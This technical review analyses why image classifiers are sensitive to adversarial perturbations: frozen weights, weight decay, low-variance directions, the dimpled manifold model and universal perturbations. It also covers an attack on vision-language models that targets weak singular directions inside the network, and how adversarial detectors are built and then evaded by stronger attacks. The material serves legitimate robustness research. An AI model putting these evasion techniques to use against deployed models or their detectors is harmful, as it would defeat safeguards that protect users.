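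This works only if the filters are small. A filter as large as the image, wrapping around at the edges, would train only on shifted copies of low-pass images. These shifts add no new frequencies, so training would not change the filter's weights at the missing frequencies, even though the network applies the filter at every position.

Some patch patterns also have much less variance than others. If all the remaining frequencies were equally strong, the 3 by 3 pattern with the least variance would have about 1/360 of the variance of the pattern with the most. The gap is wider in photographs because their higher frequencies are weaker. Training can change the filter weights along low-variance patterns, but it may do so slowly.

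Training all the weights doesn't guarantee insensitivity, either. For a row filter with weights (a, b, c), the response to a uniform area is a + b + c. The response to the crest of a wave that repeats every four pixels is b, because its neighbours are zero. The response to the finest stripes, (−1, 1, −1), is b − a − c, which equals

2 × (response to the crest) − (response to the uniform area).

The filter's response to frequencies absent from the training data therefore depends on its response to frequencies in or near that data. A blurring filter with weights (¼, ½, ¼) has responses of 1 to the uniform area and ½ to the crest, so its response to the finest stripes is 0. An edge detector with weights (−½, 1, −½) has responses of 0 and 1, so its response to the stripes is 2. Training on low frequencies could produce either filter.

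The mathematics implies only that low-pass images train every weight of a small filter. The claim that this training made the DenseNet insensitive to high frequencies is an inference from the experiment. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work.

### How much weight decay removes

Weight decay can erase frozen weights even in a fully connected network, because each step multiplies them by 1 minus the product of the learning rate (the step size) and the decay strength. A typical CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs with 128 images per step takes 78,200 steps. At a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the remaining fraction is

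(1 − 0.00005)⁷⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02.

The low-pass experiment used the same decay, 0.0005, but a shorter run of 50 epochs (about 19,550 steps) and a learning rate that rose to 0.21 and then fell. If the rate started and ended near zero, it averaged about 0.105, and decay would shrink a frozen weight to 36% of its initial value.

However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also used momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. In the standard implementation, their setting of 0.9 multiplies the effect of a steady pull in one direction by about ten. Weight decay is such a pull, so momentum turns a mild reduction into an almost complete one.

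| Training run | Steps | Frozen weight left, without momentum | Frozen weight left, with momentum of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs at a constant rate of 0.1 | 78,200 | 2% | practically none |
| Low-pass training from scratch, 50 epochs | 19,550 | 36% | 0.003% |
| Low-pass training after training on both low-pass and high-pass images, 30 epochs | 11,730 | 86% | 23% |

The theorem covers plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate. The momentum figures are approximations based on the sum of the learning rates over each run. They measure only how much the frozen weights shrink, but the network's sensitivity depends on the size of those weights relative to the trained ones. Weight decay also acts on the trained weights, so the relative reduction may be smaller.

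For the network trained from scratch, weight decay was strong enough to have removed nearly all of any sensitivity left by frozen weights. It explains the last row of the table less convincingly. The learning rate in that run started at only 0.05 and fell steadily, so even with momentum, decay alone would have shrunk any weights that the low-pass images didn't affect to 23% of their original size. Shrinking the weights uniformly by that much would make the margins about four times as long, but the measured high-frequency margins became very large and accuracy on high-pass images fell to chance. The low-pass images probably also retrained the shared filters and the later layers, though this is an inference.

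### Two measures of sensitivity

The two research groups also measure different things. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare margins between sets of directions and call a network invariant where its margins are relatively large. Melamed and colleagues give a lower bound on the size of the gradient across all the empty directions together. A network can have relatively large margins along the empty directions and still have a gradient across them that meets this bound.

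Their formula gives a rough estimate of how sensitive such a network would be in the low-pass experiment. In a two-layer network with 3,072 inputs, 2,304 empty dimensions and half its neurons active, the typical frozen gradient is √(0.5 × 2,304/3,072), or 0.61. If the output is 5 and the boundary is flat, the boundary is about 8 units away.

But each window in the CIFAR-10 margin measurements covered only 8 by 8 frequencies in three colours, or 192 dimensions. Within one window, the same network would have a frozen gradient of only 0.18 and a margin of about 28 units. The ordinary DenseNet had margins of a few units, so a margin of 28 would look like invariance on the same plot, even though every frozen weight would still be at its initial size.

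This accounts for part of the result. The median margins of the network trained on low-pass images needed a scale of up to 200 units, well above 28. Plain weight decay over 50 epochs would raise the 28 to about 79, and decay with momentum would raise it much further. However, these estimates come from a two-layer formula, and a DenseNet has many more layers, which could amplify or weaken the response.

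A similar calculation suggests that some images were closer to the decision boundary than the single-window margins imply. For one test image in twenty, the margin in the highest window was 5.05 units or less. The empty dimensions are equivalent to 12 such windows. If the network were equally sensitive in all 12 and its boundary were flat, a search over all of them together would find a margin √12 times shorter, or about 1.5 units. The paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues doesn't report this combined margin.

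Another experiment in the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues comes closer to the setting of the theorem. Their second artificial dataset has two class features. The first is a coordinate equal to +ε or −ε, depending on the class, so it is zero for every input when ε is 0. Along the second, the two classes alternate every 10 units. The researchers trained fully connected networks without weight decay on versions of this dataset, and report that the networks were almost invariant along the first coordinate for ε below 0.2, including in an example with ε = 0.

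That result fits both the claim of invariance and the theory of frozen weights, because the theory also predicts very little sensitivity along one empty direction. With 100 input dimensions and half the neurons active, the two-layer formula gives a typical slope of √(0.5/100), or 0.07. To separate classes 10 units apart with outputs of +5 and −5, a network needs an average slope of 1 along the other feature. It would therefore be about 14 times less sensitive along the empty coordinate, and the boundary in that direction would be about 70 units away.

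### Convolutional networks before training

Random starting weights can make a trained convolutional network sensitive to frequencies missing from the training data only if the untrained network responds to those frequencies. Two recent theoretical papers study untrained convolutional networks.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that such networks usually have an adversarial example near any given input. He treats an input as a set of positions, each with d channels, such as the three colour values of a pixel. The proof considers all the inputs that result from rotating the channel values in the same way at every position. If the random weights have no preferred direction and the activation function satisfies σ(−x) = −σ(x), the network's output is positive for as many of these inputs as it is negative.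 In high dimensions, nearly every point in the set is then close to inputs of both signs. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), the perturbation is no longer than

τ‖x‖_sp / √(d − 2),

where ‖x‖_sp is the spectral norm of the input, which is at most its ordinary length. Another theorem covers ReLU networks of constant depth with enough channels.

The bound isn't informative for photographs. The first theorem requires an even number of channels, and with four channels the guaranteed perturbation would already be longer than the input. The proof's method of rotating the channels the same way at every pixel also can't produce perturbations at missing frequencies. It mixes the colours but creates no new spatial frequencies, so every rotated version of a low-pass image is also low-pass.

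Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of a random convolutional network's output with a probability of at least 95%. For an input x with N coordinates, most of them not close to zero, the step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√N. This is about as short as possible, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order.

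To prove this, they split the input into spatial frequencies. A convolutional layer acts on each frequency separately, so they can bound its effect on one frequency at a time. They find that at every frequency, all the singular values of a random layer, which measure how strongly it passes different patterns, lie between two positive constants. The layer therefore doesn't block any frequency entirely, though it may discard some combinations of channels.

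The theorem doesn't cover ordinary image classifiers. It assumes a constant number of layers, a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, and enough input channels relative to both the number of positions and the number of output channels. A colour photograph has only three channels, and the first layer of a typical classifier turns them into dozens. The constants are also extremely loose. Even with a single convolutional layer, the proof guarantees only that some step shorter than about 15,000 units is enough, whereas two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55 units apart.

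If the weights of a filter applied to photographs are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, its average squared response is the same at every frequency. An untrained first layer with many such filters therefore responds to high frequencies about as strongly as to low ones, although pooling in later layers may weaken the response to high frequencies.

Sensitivity before training doesn't imply sensitivity afterwards. Both papers rely on weights that are still random, and Daniely's first theorem also requires the first layer to be independent of the later ones. Training breaks these conditions, except in weights that don't change. In a network with small filters, training on low-pass images can change every weight.

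The output also grows during training, which moves the boundary farther away. With a slope of 0.61 and a flat boundary, increasing the output from 0.5 to 5 increases the distance from less than 1 unit to about 8.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Training four networks on the same low-pass images would separate most of these effects. Two would have a fully connected first layer and two would have small convolutional filters, and one network in each pair would be trained with weight decay. For each explanation, the table gives the expected sensitivity to the missing frequencies if only that explanation mattered.

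| Explanation | Fully connected, no decay | Fully connected, decay | Convolutional, no decay | Convolutional, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only noise suppresses a direction | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Small filters remove the sensitivity | Sensitive | Sensitive | Insensitive | Insensitive |
| Weight decay removes the sensitivity | Sensitive | Insensitive | Sensitive | Insensitive |
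| Single windows hide the sensitivity | Large margins in each window, much smaller over all windows | Same | Same | Same |

Theory already predicts the results for the fully connected networks, and the DenseNet provides evidence about convolutional networks with weight decay, at least within single windows. The convolutional network without weight decay is therefore the most important case. If it is also insensitive, training small filters on low-pass images is enough to remove the sensitivity. If it stays sensitive while the version with decay does not, weight decay is responsible.

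The experiment would need to use several attacks to measure margins both within single windows and over all 2,304 empty dimensions. It should also compare the gradient with the size of the output, before and after training, because weight decay affects both. The networks should train with ordinary gradient descent, since Adam can move weights that would otherwise not change. Random cropping would spoil the test if it shifted the filtered images and filled the gap with black pixels, because the resulting edge contains high frequencies.

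Repeating the experiment with faint noise in the missing frequencies would test the remaining explanation. In the linear regression calculation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks a useless weight to 1% of its starting value in about 4,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The original 50-epoch run was more than four times as long, so the fully connected network without weight decay should lose most of its sensitivity too.

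## Do adversarial perturbations lie in low-variance directions?

Photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so an attack on an ordinary classifier can use directions of any variance. The competing explanations of sensitivity predict different directions for the smallest successful perturbations.

| Explanation | Where the smallest perturbations should lie |
|---|---|
| Boundaries follow discriminative features | Along whichever class features the network uses, whatever their variance |
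| Architecture favours some directions | Along the architecture's first NADs |
| Training fits noise | Along directions of low but non-zero variance |
| Training converges too slowly | Along high-variance directions at first, moving to useful low-variance ones as training continues |
| Starting weights stay frozen | Evenly across all the directions in which the data vary little or not at all |

If a network is roughly linear near an image, the smallest adversarial perturbation points along the input gradient, so these predictions about its direction also apply to the gradient.

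The prediction for fitted noise changes with regularization. In linear regression with a ridge penalty k, noise in the labels gives the weight along a component of variance λ a typical size proportional to

√λ / (λ + k).

The noise weights peak at an intermediate variance, where λ equals k, instead of growing steadily as the variance falls. Early stopping has a similar effect. Adversarial perturbations concentrated in the middle of the variance range would therefore be consistent with fitted noise.

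### The share expected by chance

The energy of a perturbation is its squared length. On average, a random perturbation spreads its energy evenly over all mutually perpendicular directions, so any k of the 3,072 principal components receive k/3,072 of it. The table applies this to CIFAR-10, using variance figures from Melamed and colleagues and from Prach and Lampert.

| Principal components | Share of the images' variance | Share of a random perturbation's energy |
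|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 0.5% |
| 1 to 98 | 90% | 3% |
| 1 to 216 | 95% | 7% |
| 513 to 3,072 | about 2% | 83% |
| 2,049 to 3,072 | 0.02% | 33% |

A perturbation can have most of its energy in low-variance directions and still have more in high-variance directions than a random perturbation would. Suppose 90% of its energy lies outside the first 98 components. A random perturbation would have 97% there, so this one has about three times as much energy in the high-variance components as a random one (10% versus 3%).

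### Perturbations along principal components

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured how much of each perturbation lies along each component. From a public competition on predicting test accuracy, Mouton took small convolutional networks, choosing the best, median and worst for each of four training sets: CIFAR-10, an augmented version of it, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10). For each network, Mouton used a version of DeepFool with shortened steps to find perturbations for 10,000 images while keeping pixel values in their valid range.

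Mouton divided the components into three groups. The top group holds about 70% of the variance, the middle group the next 29% and the lowest group the last 1%. The top group contributed about 1% or less of the perturbations. The lowest group contributed between 40% and 80%, depending on the network and dataset, but only because it has so many components. The middle group contributed the most per component.

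On CIFAR-10, most of these shares are close to those of a random perturbation. The top group has about 15 components, since the first 16 hold 72% of the variance, so a random perturbation would have 0.5% there. The lowest group starts after component 512, so a random perturbation would have at most 83% there. Only the middle group has a clearly larger share than it would by chance. Mouton is right that the perturbations lie mostly outside the top components, but random noise would too, to about the same degree.

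The percentages are shares of the summed absolute coefficients, so they understate the middle components' share of the energy. Suppose a perturbation had a coefficient of 3 along each of 600 middle components and 1 along each of the 2,400 lowest ones. The lowest components would have 57% of the summed coefficients but only 31% of the energy. Random noise would have 80% of its energy there.

Another of Mouton's experiments suggests that the lowest-variance components have little effect individually. Mouton restricted DeepFool to ten neighbouring components at a time, on CIFAR-10 and one other dataset. Beyond about the 1,000th component, the margins grew and it became hard for DeepFool to find a decision boundary among valid images.

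At the other extreme, Mouton searched only the top three to eight components. The resulting perturbations were easy to see, blacking out parts of a CIFAR-10 image or changing its colours. The smallest unrestricted perturbations barely use these high-variance directions, yet margins measured in them predicted networks' test accuracy much better than unrestricted margins did. Their average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.19 for unrestricted margins.

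A peak in the middle of the profile could come from noise fitted by a network that stopped training early, or from real class information in those components. The profile isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because it shows where a perturbation lies but not whether the features it uses would generalize to new images. Neither frozen weights nor unregularized noise fitting would produce such a peak alone.

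Mouton also suggests that the profile helps explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same data had similar profiles. But two perturbations can have identical profiles and still be perpendicular, because the profile discards the sign of every coefficient. Two samples of random noise, for example, would have almost the same profile, yet neither would work in place of the other.

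### Correlations between pixels

In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) compared perturbations with images differently. They trained a convolutional network with nine hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and attacked every test image with PGD, DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step using only the sign of each gradient entry. They then computed the covariance between pixels across all perturbations.

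Nearby pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and even pixels far apart are correlated. The correlations in the perturbations died out within a much shorter distance for all three attacks. The perturbations therefore had more of their energy at high frequencies, which made them more finely grained than the images. Roth and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to local patterns and too little to large-scale ones.

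Independent random noise has no correlation between neighbouring pixels. The perturbations were therefore finer than photographs but coarser than noise, which agrees with the middle position that Mouton found.

The attack itself can also push energy into directions where the network is less sensitive. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) point out in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that an attack that limits the change per pixel moves nearly every pixel by the full amount, however little that pixel affects the output. If the gradient is 1 for one pixel and 0.1 for another, the second has about 1% of the gradient's energy but half of the perturbation's. DeepFool avoids this because it measures Euclidean length, so its results are better evidence about the network.

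### Leaving the data manifold

Other researchers measure whether perturbations leave a curved surface fitted to the data. Mouton reports that Stutz, Hein and Schiele did this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), using generative models to approximate the surface for each class. They found that regular adversarial examples leave the surface. Some adversarial examples lie on it, but Stutz, Hein and Schiele regard these as ordinary generalization errors, meaning plausible images that the classifier gets wrong.

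Almost any small perturbation leaves the data manifold. If a CIFAR-10 class has an intrinsic dimension of about 20, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, a small random perturbation has only 20/3,072, or 0.7%, of its energy along the manifold. An adversarial perturbation would need an even smaller share along the manifold to show that a network is especially sensitive off it.

#### The dimpled manifold model

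Shamir and colleagues propose a geometric explanation of why adversarial perturbations leave the surface that contains the images. They argue that training has two phases. In the "clinging" phase, the decision boundary quickly moves close to this surface. In the slower "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly one way or the other to put each training image on the correct side. The resulting boundary lies almost flat against the surface, with shallow dimples around the images.

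On this view, the shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the surface. The perturbation doesn't resemble the other class because it doesn't move the input towards images of that class. Shamir and colleagues think networks develop steep gradients in the perpendicular directions because steep gradients allow shallow dimples, which are easier to learn than deep ones.

They illustrated this with a two-layer network of 4,000 hidden units trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. In both cases, the boundary first moved towards the data and then developed dimples, and the gradients were nearly perpendicular to the data. They also tracked a ResNet-50 while it trained on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further.

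For real images, Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small set of numbers and reconstruct it from them. Changing each number slightly shows how the image can move along the surface, and together these movements define a flat approximation to the surface near that image. The researchers then split perturbations from a Euclidean PGD attack into parts along this approximation and perpendicular to it, and ran separate attacks restricted to each set of directions.

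The energy shares in the table come from their average length ratios, so they are approximate.

| Dataset | Surface dimensions ÷ input dimensions | Random perturbation's energy along the surface | Adversarial perturbation's energy along the surface | Length of an attack along the surface ÷ unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 ÷ 784 | 2.0% | 7.4% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) | 128 ÷ 3,072 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 6.2 |
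| ImageNet (goldfish and white sharks) | 3,584 ÷ 150,528 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 5.7 |

Attacks perpendicular to the surface were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones, and attacks along it were much longer. But a network equally sensitive in every direction would give similar results. For such a network, attacks along the surface would be 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times as long as unrestricted ones on the three datasets, because the surface has so few dimensions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial perturbations had more energy along the surface than random noise would. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were more concentrated in the perpendicular directions than random noise would be. The attack settings may also exaggerate the CIFAR-10 value in the last column. The attack along the surface took steps of 1.2 units, ten times as long as the other attacks' steps, and stopped at the first success, so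 it could overshoot the boundary considerably.

The fitted surface is also too far from the images to support conclusions about such small perturbations. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 units between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while their PGD perturbations were at most 0.5 units long. The mean squared error they report implies a smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is longer than any of the perturbations. The images therefore vary in directions that the analysis counts as off-manifold.

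#### Objections to the explanation

The claim that shallow dimples are easier to learn has a gap. Let u be a position along the surface, z the height above it and h(u) the height of the boundary. Close to the surface, the network's output is roughly

g(u, z) = s · (z − h(u)),

where s is the slope in the perpendicular direction. The training images have z = 0, so their outputs are −s · h(u). To give one image an output of +5 and its neighbour −5, a network with s = 50 needs dimples 0.1 units deep, and a network with s = 5 needs dimples 1 unit deep. Both have the same outputs on the surface and the same training loss. They also need the same steepness between the two images, so a larger s doesn't make the labels any easier to fit.

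The perpendicular gradients have another possible explanation, at least for data that lie in a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues describe how training leaves the weight components perpendicular to that subspace at their starting values, so the gradients there could be left over from initialization and serve no purpose.

The distance curve for ResNet-50 is weak evidence that the boundary clings to the surface, because the curve doesn't distinguish between directions. A boundary that moved closer along discriminative features within the surface would produce the same fall in distance.

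Shamir and colleagues also use their model to explain how a network can learn from perturbed images with the wrong labels, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below every cat and ε above every dog. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and labels them "dog", and moves dogs up by 2ε and labels them "cat". If the boundary of a second network trained on the moved images passes ε from each of them, it lies between each moved image and its original, so the second network classifies the originals correctly.

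However, a flat boundary at the original height would also separate the moved images, at twice the distance and without any dimples. The original images would lie on that boundary, so the network could not classify them. The explanation works only if clinging leads training to produce the more complicated, dimpled boundary, and the experiments don't test this.

Shamir and colleagues say their account could complement the one based on useful but imperceptible features. They leave transfer between networks as the main open problem.

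### Low-frequency perturbations

Some attacks succeed while using only low frequencies, where natural images have most of their variance. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites two examples, by Guo and colleagues (2018) and Yin and colleagues (2019). If classifiers were sensitive only in low-variance directions, such attacks should be very inefficient.

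Frequency is an imperfect guide to variance, though. The red, green and blue values in a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so a broad change in brightness has far more variance than an equally broad pattern that adds red and removes green. An attack restricted to low frequencies can use either pattern. The link between low frequency and high variance also depends on the data, and it reverses when researchers flip the frequencies of every image.

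Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in frequency windows that all had the same number of dimensions, so no window would have a smaller margin just because it had more dimensions. The small low-frequency margins on MNIST and ImageNet are therefore clear evidence that the networks are more sensitive in directions that mostly have high variance. Margins on CIFAR-10 were nearly uniform across frequencies and don't show this pattern.

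Low frequencies can be more sensitive even if most of a perturbation's energy lies elsewhere. Suppose a network is three times as sensitive in each of the 192 lowest-frequency dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image as in each of the other 2,880. In the linear approximation, the smallest perturbation would have

(9 × 192) / (9 × 192 + 2,880) = 37.5%

of its energy at low frequencies. The other 62.5% would be at higher frequencies, but an attack using only low frequencies would need a perturbation just 1.6 times as long. In a random subspace of the same size, it would need one four times as long.

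### Searching fewer directions

A sensitive subspace with few dimensions is particularly useful to a black-box attacker, who can see a network's outputs but not its weights. The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly in one direction at a time and comparing the outputs. In the example above, testing only directions in the subspace takes about 192 comparisons instead of 3,072.

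Dohmatob and colleagues study when adversarial perturbations can be found within a given subspace. They call a subspace adversarially viable if, for most inputs, the input gradient's projection onto it is at least α times as long as the gradient itself. To fool a linear classifier, perturbations within such a subspace need to be at most 1/α times as long as unrestricted ones. For a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, α is about √(k/d).

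They extend this to nonlinear classifiers by limiting how fast the gradient can change. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, the share of inputs in one class that perturbations of length ε can move into the other is at least

P( g(X)/‖∇g(X)‖ ≤ αε/2 ) − δ − γ,

provided ε is no more than αβ/L. Here δ is the chance that too little of the gradient lies in the subspace, and γ is the share of inputs where the gradient is shorter than β. For random subspaces, the bound is an average over the choice of subspace. In their experiments, which included a LeNet trained to separate MNIST 0s from 8s, the measured rates stayed above their predicted lower bounds.

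An attack can succeed even when it is confined to a random subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack on ImageNet that succeeds more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000. The gradient's projection onto a random subspace of that size is typically a tenth as long as the full gradient, so perturbations in the subspace have to be about ten times as long as the best unrestricted ones. Therefore, only the length of the perturbations, not the attack's success, can show whether a network is unusually sensitive in a given subspace.

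### One perturbation for many inputs

If the gradients at different inputs share a direction, a single perturbation along it can change the class of many inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues find such directions by scaling the gradient at each input to length one and applying principal component analysis to the scaled gradients. The method resembles the one for finding neural anisotropy directions, but it averages over many inputs to one trained network instead of over many untrained networks.

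If the first k eigenvalues add up to s_k, the average squared length of a gradient's part in the corresponding subspace is at least s_k. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs where that part is shorter than α is at most

(1 − s_k) / (1 − α²).

For example, if the leading eigenvectors account for 90% of the gradients' energy, the gradient's projection onto the subspace they span is less than half the gradient's length for at most 13% of inputs.

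In the experiments, the largest eigenvalue was far larger than the others. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the first eigenvector from 1,000 examples and used it as a perturbation on a separate test set. The share of inputs on which it fooled the network rose rapidly as they increased the perturbation's length.

These eigenvectors come from the gradients, so they need not match the principal components of the images, and a universal perturbation could lie in high-variance or low-variance directions. Dohmatob and colleagues also subtract the average gradient before computing the eigenvectors, which can remove the most useful direction. For a linear classifier, the average gradient is the only direction that matters, so subtracting it leaves nothing.

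They also prove that a universal perturbation can exist for purely geometric reasons. Suppose the inputs of one class are spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1. In high dimensions, nearly all of them lie close to the surface, so a short step in any fixed direction takes most of them outside. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of 0.1 moves at least 97% of them out of the ball. Real images don't fill their class's region this way. If they did, random noise would be a good attack.

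### Weak directions inside vision-language models

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, look for vulnerable directions inside a network instead of in its input. They study Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, which answer questions about images. Many layers in these models multiply a list of internal values, called activations, by a matrix of weights W. The right singular vectors of W are perpendicular directions in the space of those activations. Moving the activations one unit along one of these directions changes the layer's output by a distance equal to its singular value. The bottom singular directions have singular values close to zero, so moving the activations along them barely changes the output.

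A layer's bottom singular directions are quite different from low-variance input directions because they depend on that layer's weights rather than on how the training images differ. Low-variance input directions are a problem if the network responds to them too strongly, whereas a layer hardly responds to its bottom singular directions. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that an attack can hide information by moving the activations into directions that the next layer suppresses.

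To test this, they designed an attack that pushes activations towards the bottom singular directions of selected layers and usually also changes the activations as much as possible. They compared it with six existing attacks on 100 ImageNet images per setting, asking each model what the image showed. They scored each attack by how similar the model's answer was to its original one. On Qwen2.5-VL, a score for similarity of meaning was 8% to 20% lower under the new attack than under the strongest existing attack. It was at most 7.5% lower on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 0.8% lower on Gemma 3. Pushing activations towards the top singular directions of Qwen2.5-VL instead caused only minor damage.

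An existing attack that wasn't designed to target these directions also moved activations towards them in some feed-forward layers, but not in attention layers. This shift may not be specific to attacks. If activations from ordinary images lie mostly outside the bottom directions, almost any disturbance would increase the share that lies in them, just as random noise moves an image away from the data manifold.

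The comparison between models is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to its having the highest proportion of near-zero singular directions. But in their own counts, 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's layers have a singular value below 0.001, compared with 24.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's, and LLaVA-1.5 also has the higher proportion at the other thresholds where the two differ. The counts are based only on each layer's smallest singular value, so they don't show how many weak directions a layer has.

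## Can low-variance components detect or remove adversarial perturbations?

An adversarial perturbation that is too faint to see can still be large compared with how much natural images vary in the same directions. Some researchers therefore detect attacks by checking whether an image's low-variance components have unusual values. Others discard those components before classification to try to remove the perturbation. Both methods worked in early tests but did much worse against stronger attacks.

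### How whitening magnifies a perturbation

Whitening, which gives every principal component a variance of 1, turns an image x into

z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − x̄).

Here x̄ is the average training image and the columns of U are the principal components, so Uᵀ(x − x̄) gives the image's position along each component. Σ is the diagonal matrix of the components' variances, so multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) divides each position by that component's standard deviation.

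Suppose two components have variances of 1 and 0.0001, so their standard deviations are 1 and 0.01. An ordinary input at (0.8, 0.005) becomes (0.8, 0.5) after whitening. A perturbation of 0.05 along both components moves the input to (0.85, 0.055), which becomes (0.85, 5.5) after whitening. The first value still looks ordinary, but the second is 5.5 standard deviations from the average.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector from this effect. It whitens an image and uses a single feature, the variance among the coefficients of the last components. This variance should be around 1 for a clean image, and a higher value suggests an attack.

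Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector on FGSM, which takes one large step, and on an iterative attack that takes many small ones. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the step size per pixel was 10/255 for FGSM and 1/255 for the iterative attack. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, and they kept only the images that the network assigned to that class with a probability above 50%. They scored the detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher value than a random clean one, which would be 50% for guessing.

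| Dataset | Coefficients used | AUROC for FGSM | AUROC for the iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 10,000th to last | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to last | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 700th to last | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These scores are less informative about neural networks than they seem, because whitening uses only the data. Random noise would also set off the detector. The pixel values of CIFAR-10 have a variance of at most 0.25 each, or 768 in total, and the last 1,024 components hold 0.02% of the total, so their average variance is at most 0.00015. Changing every pixel by 10/255 with a random sign seldom changes the predicted class, but it adds a variance of 0.0015 along each component, about ten times that limit.

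Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector with an attack that had to keep the variance of the late coefficients close to its average for clean images. This attack failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that evasion appeared difficult, but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

### Blank pixels and stronger attacks

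Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors, including this one. They used their own attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class. On MNIST, they confirmed that adversarial images had much larger late coefficients than clean ones when the attacker did not try to avoid detection.

They traced the difference to the borders of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger black square, so most border pixels are almost always black, and the last principal components consist mainly of these pixels. The last 74 components hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Typical attacks leave faint grey values in the border, where clean digits hardly ever have them.

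The detector used coefficients 700 to 784, and 74 of these 85 belong to the nearly empty components. On MNIST, it therefore did little more than check that the border had stayed black. This also explains why, in the original paper, the variance for every FGSM digit was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean digits. The total variance of MNIST is at most 196, so the standard deviation along an average component of the last 74 is at most about 10⁻¹⁵. At that scale, a change of 10/255 is more than 20 trillion standard deviations. Tanay and Griffin's digit classifier became extremely fragile after whitening for the same reason.

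On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images. The size of the attacks may explain the apparent conflict with the AUROC of 92.8% from the year before. The average perturbation that fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 network was only 0.169 units long, while an FGSM step of 10/255 can be up to 2.17 units long, with up to about 165 times the energy. Carlini and Wagner also compared the average size of each coefficient instead of its variance after whitening. Their result shows that an attack can be too small for this kind of test to detect, but it doesn't show that the 2016 scores were wrong.

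They also broke the detector with an attack designed to evade it. The earlier attempt at evasion had failed, which showed only that one search method had not found a way to do it.

The choice of attack mattered just as much for a detector that Li and Li built from the principal components of values inside the network. According to Carlini and Wagner, its first stage originally caught 80% of adversarial images made with an older attack on ImageNet, with no false alarms. Against the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40% of clean images, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

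### Later detectors

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) introduces PERT, a detector that perturbs an image's low-variance coefficients rather than checking whether they are unusual. PERT adds random noise to the last 1,000 coefficients, converts the result back to pixels and runs the classifier again. If the predicted class changes in any of up to 25 attempts, PERT classifies the image as adversarial.

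The idea is that many attacks stop soon after crossing the decision boundary, so a little noise can push the attacked image back across, while a clean image is usually farther from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, PERT gave these results with up to 25 attempts per image.

| Images | Share that PERT flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1.9% |
| FGSM | 75.29% |
| PGD | 75.14% |
| L-BFGS, an early attack that minimizes the perturbation | 95.03% |
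| Carlini–Wagner | 100% |

The pattern fits the reasoning behind the detector. PERT did best against the two attacks that minimize the perturbation and end up just past the decision boundary. FGSM and PGD use the largest perturbation allowed and can end up farther beyond it.

Even a low false alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 were a PGD attack, PERT would raise about 25 false alarms for every attack it caught. The adaptive version, APERT, also uses changes in the classifier's probabilities and stops as soon as the evidence is clear. It needed about two attempts per image on average, compared with 13 to 16 for PERT. At a false alarm rate of around 5%, it caught 84% to 98% of attacks, depending on the type.

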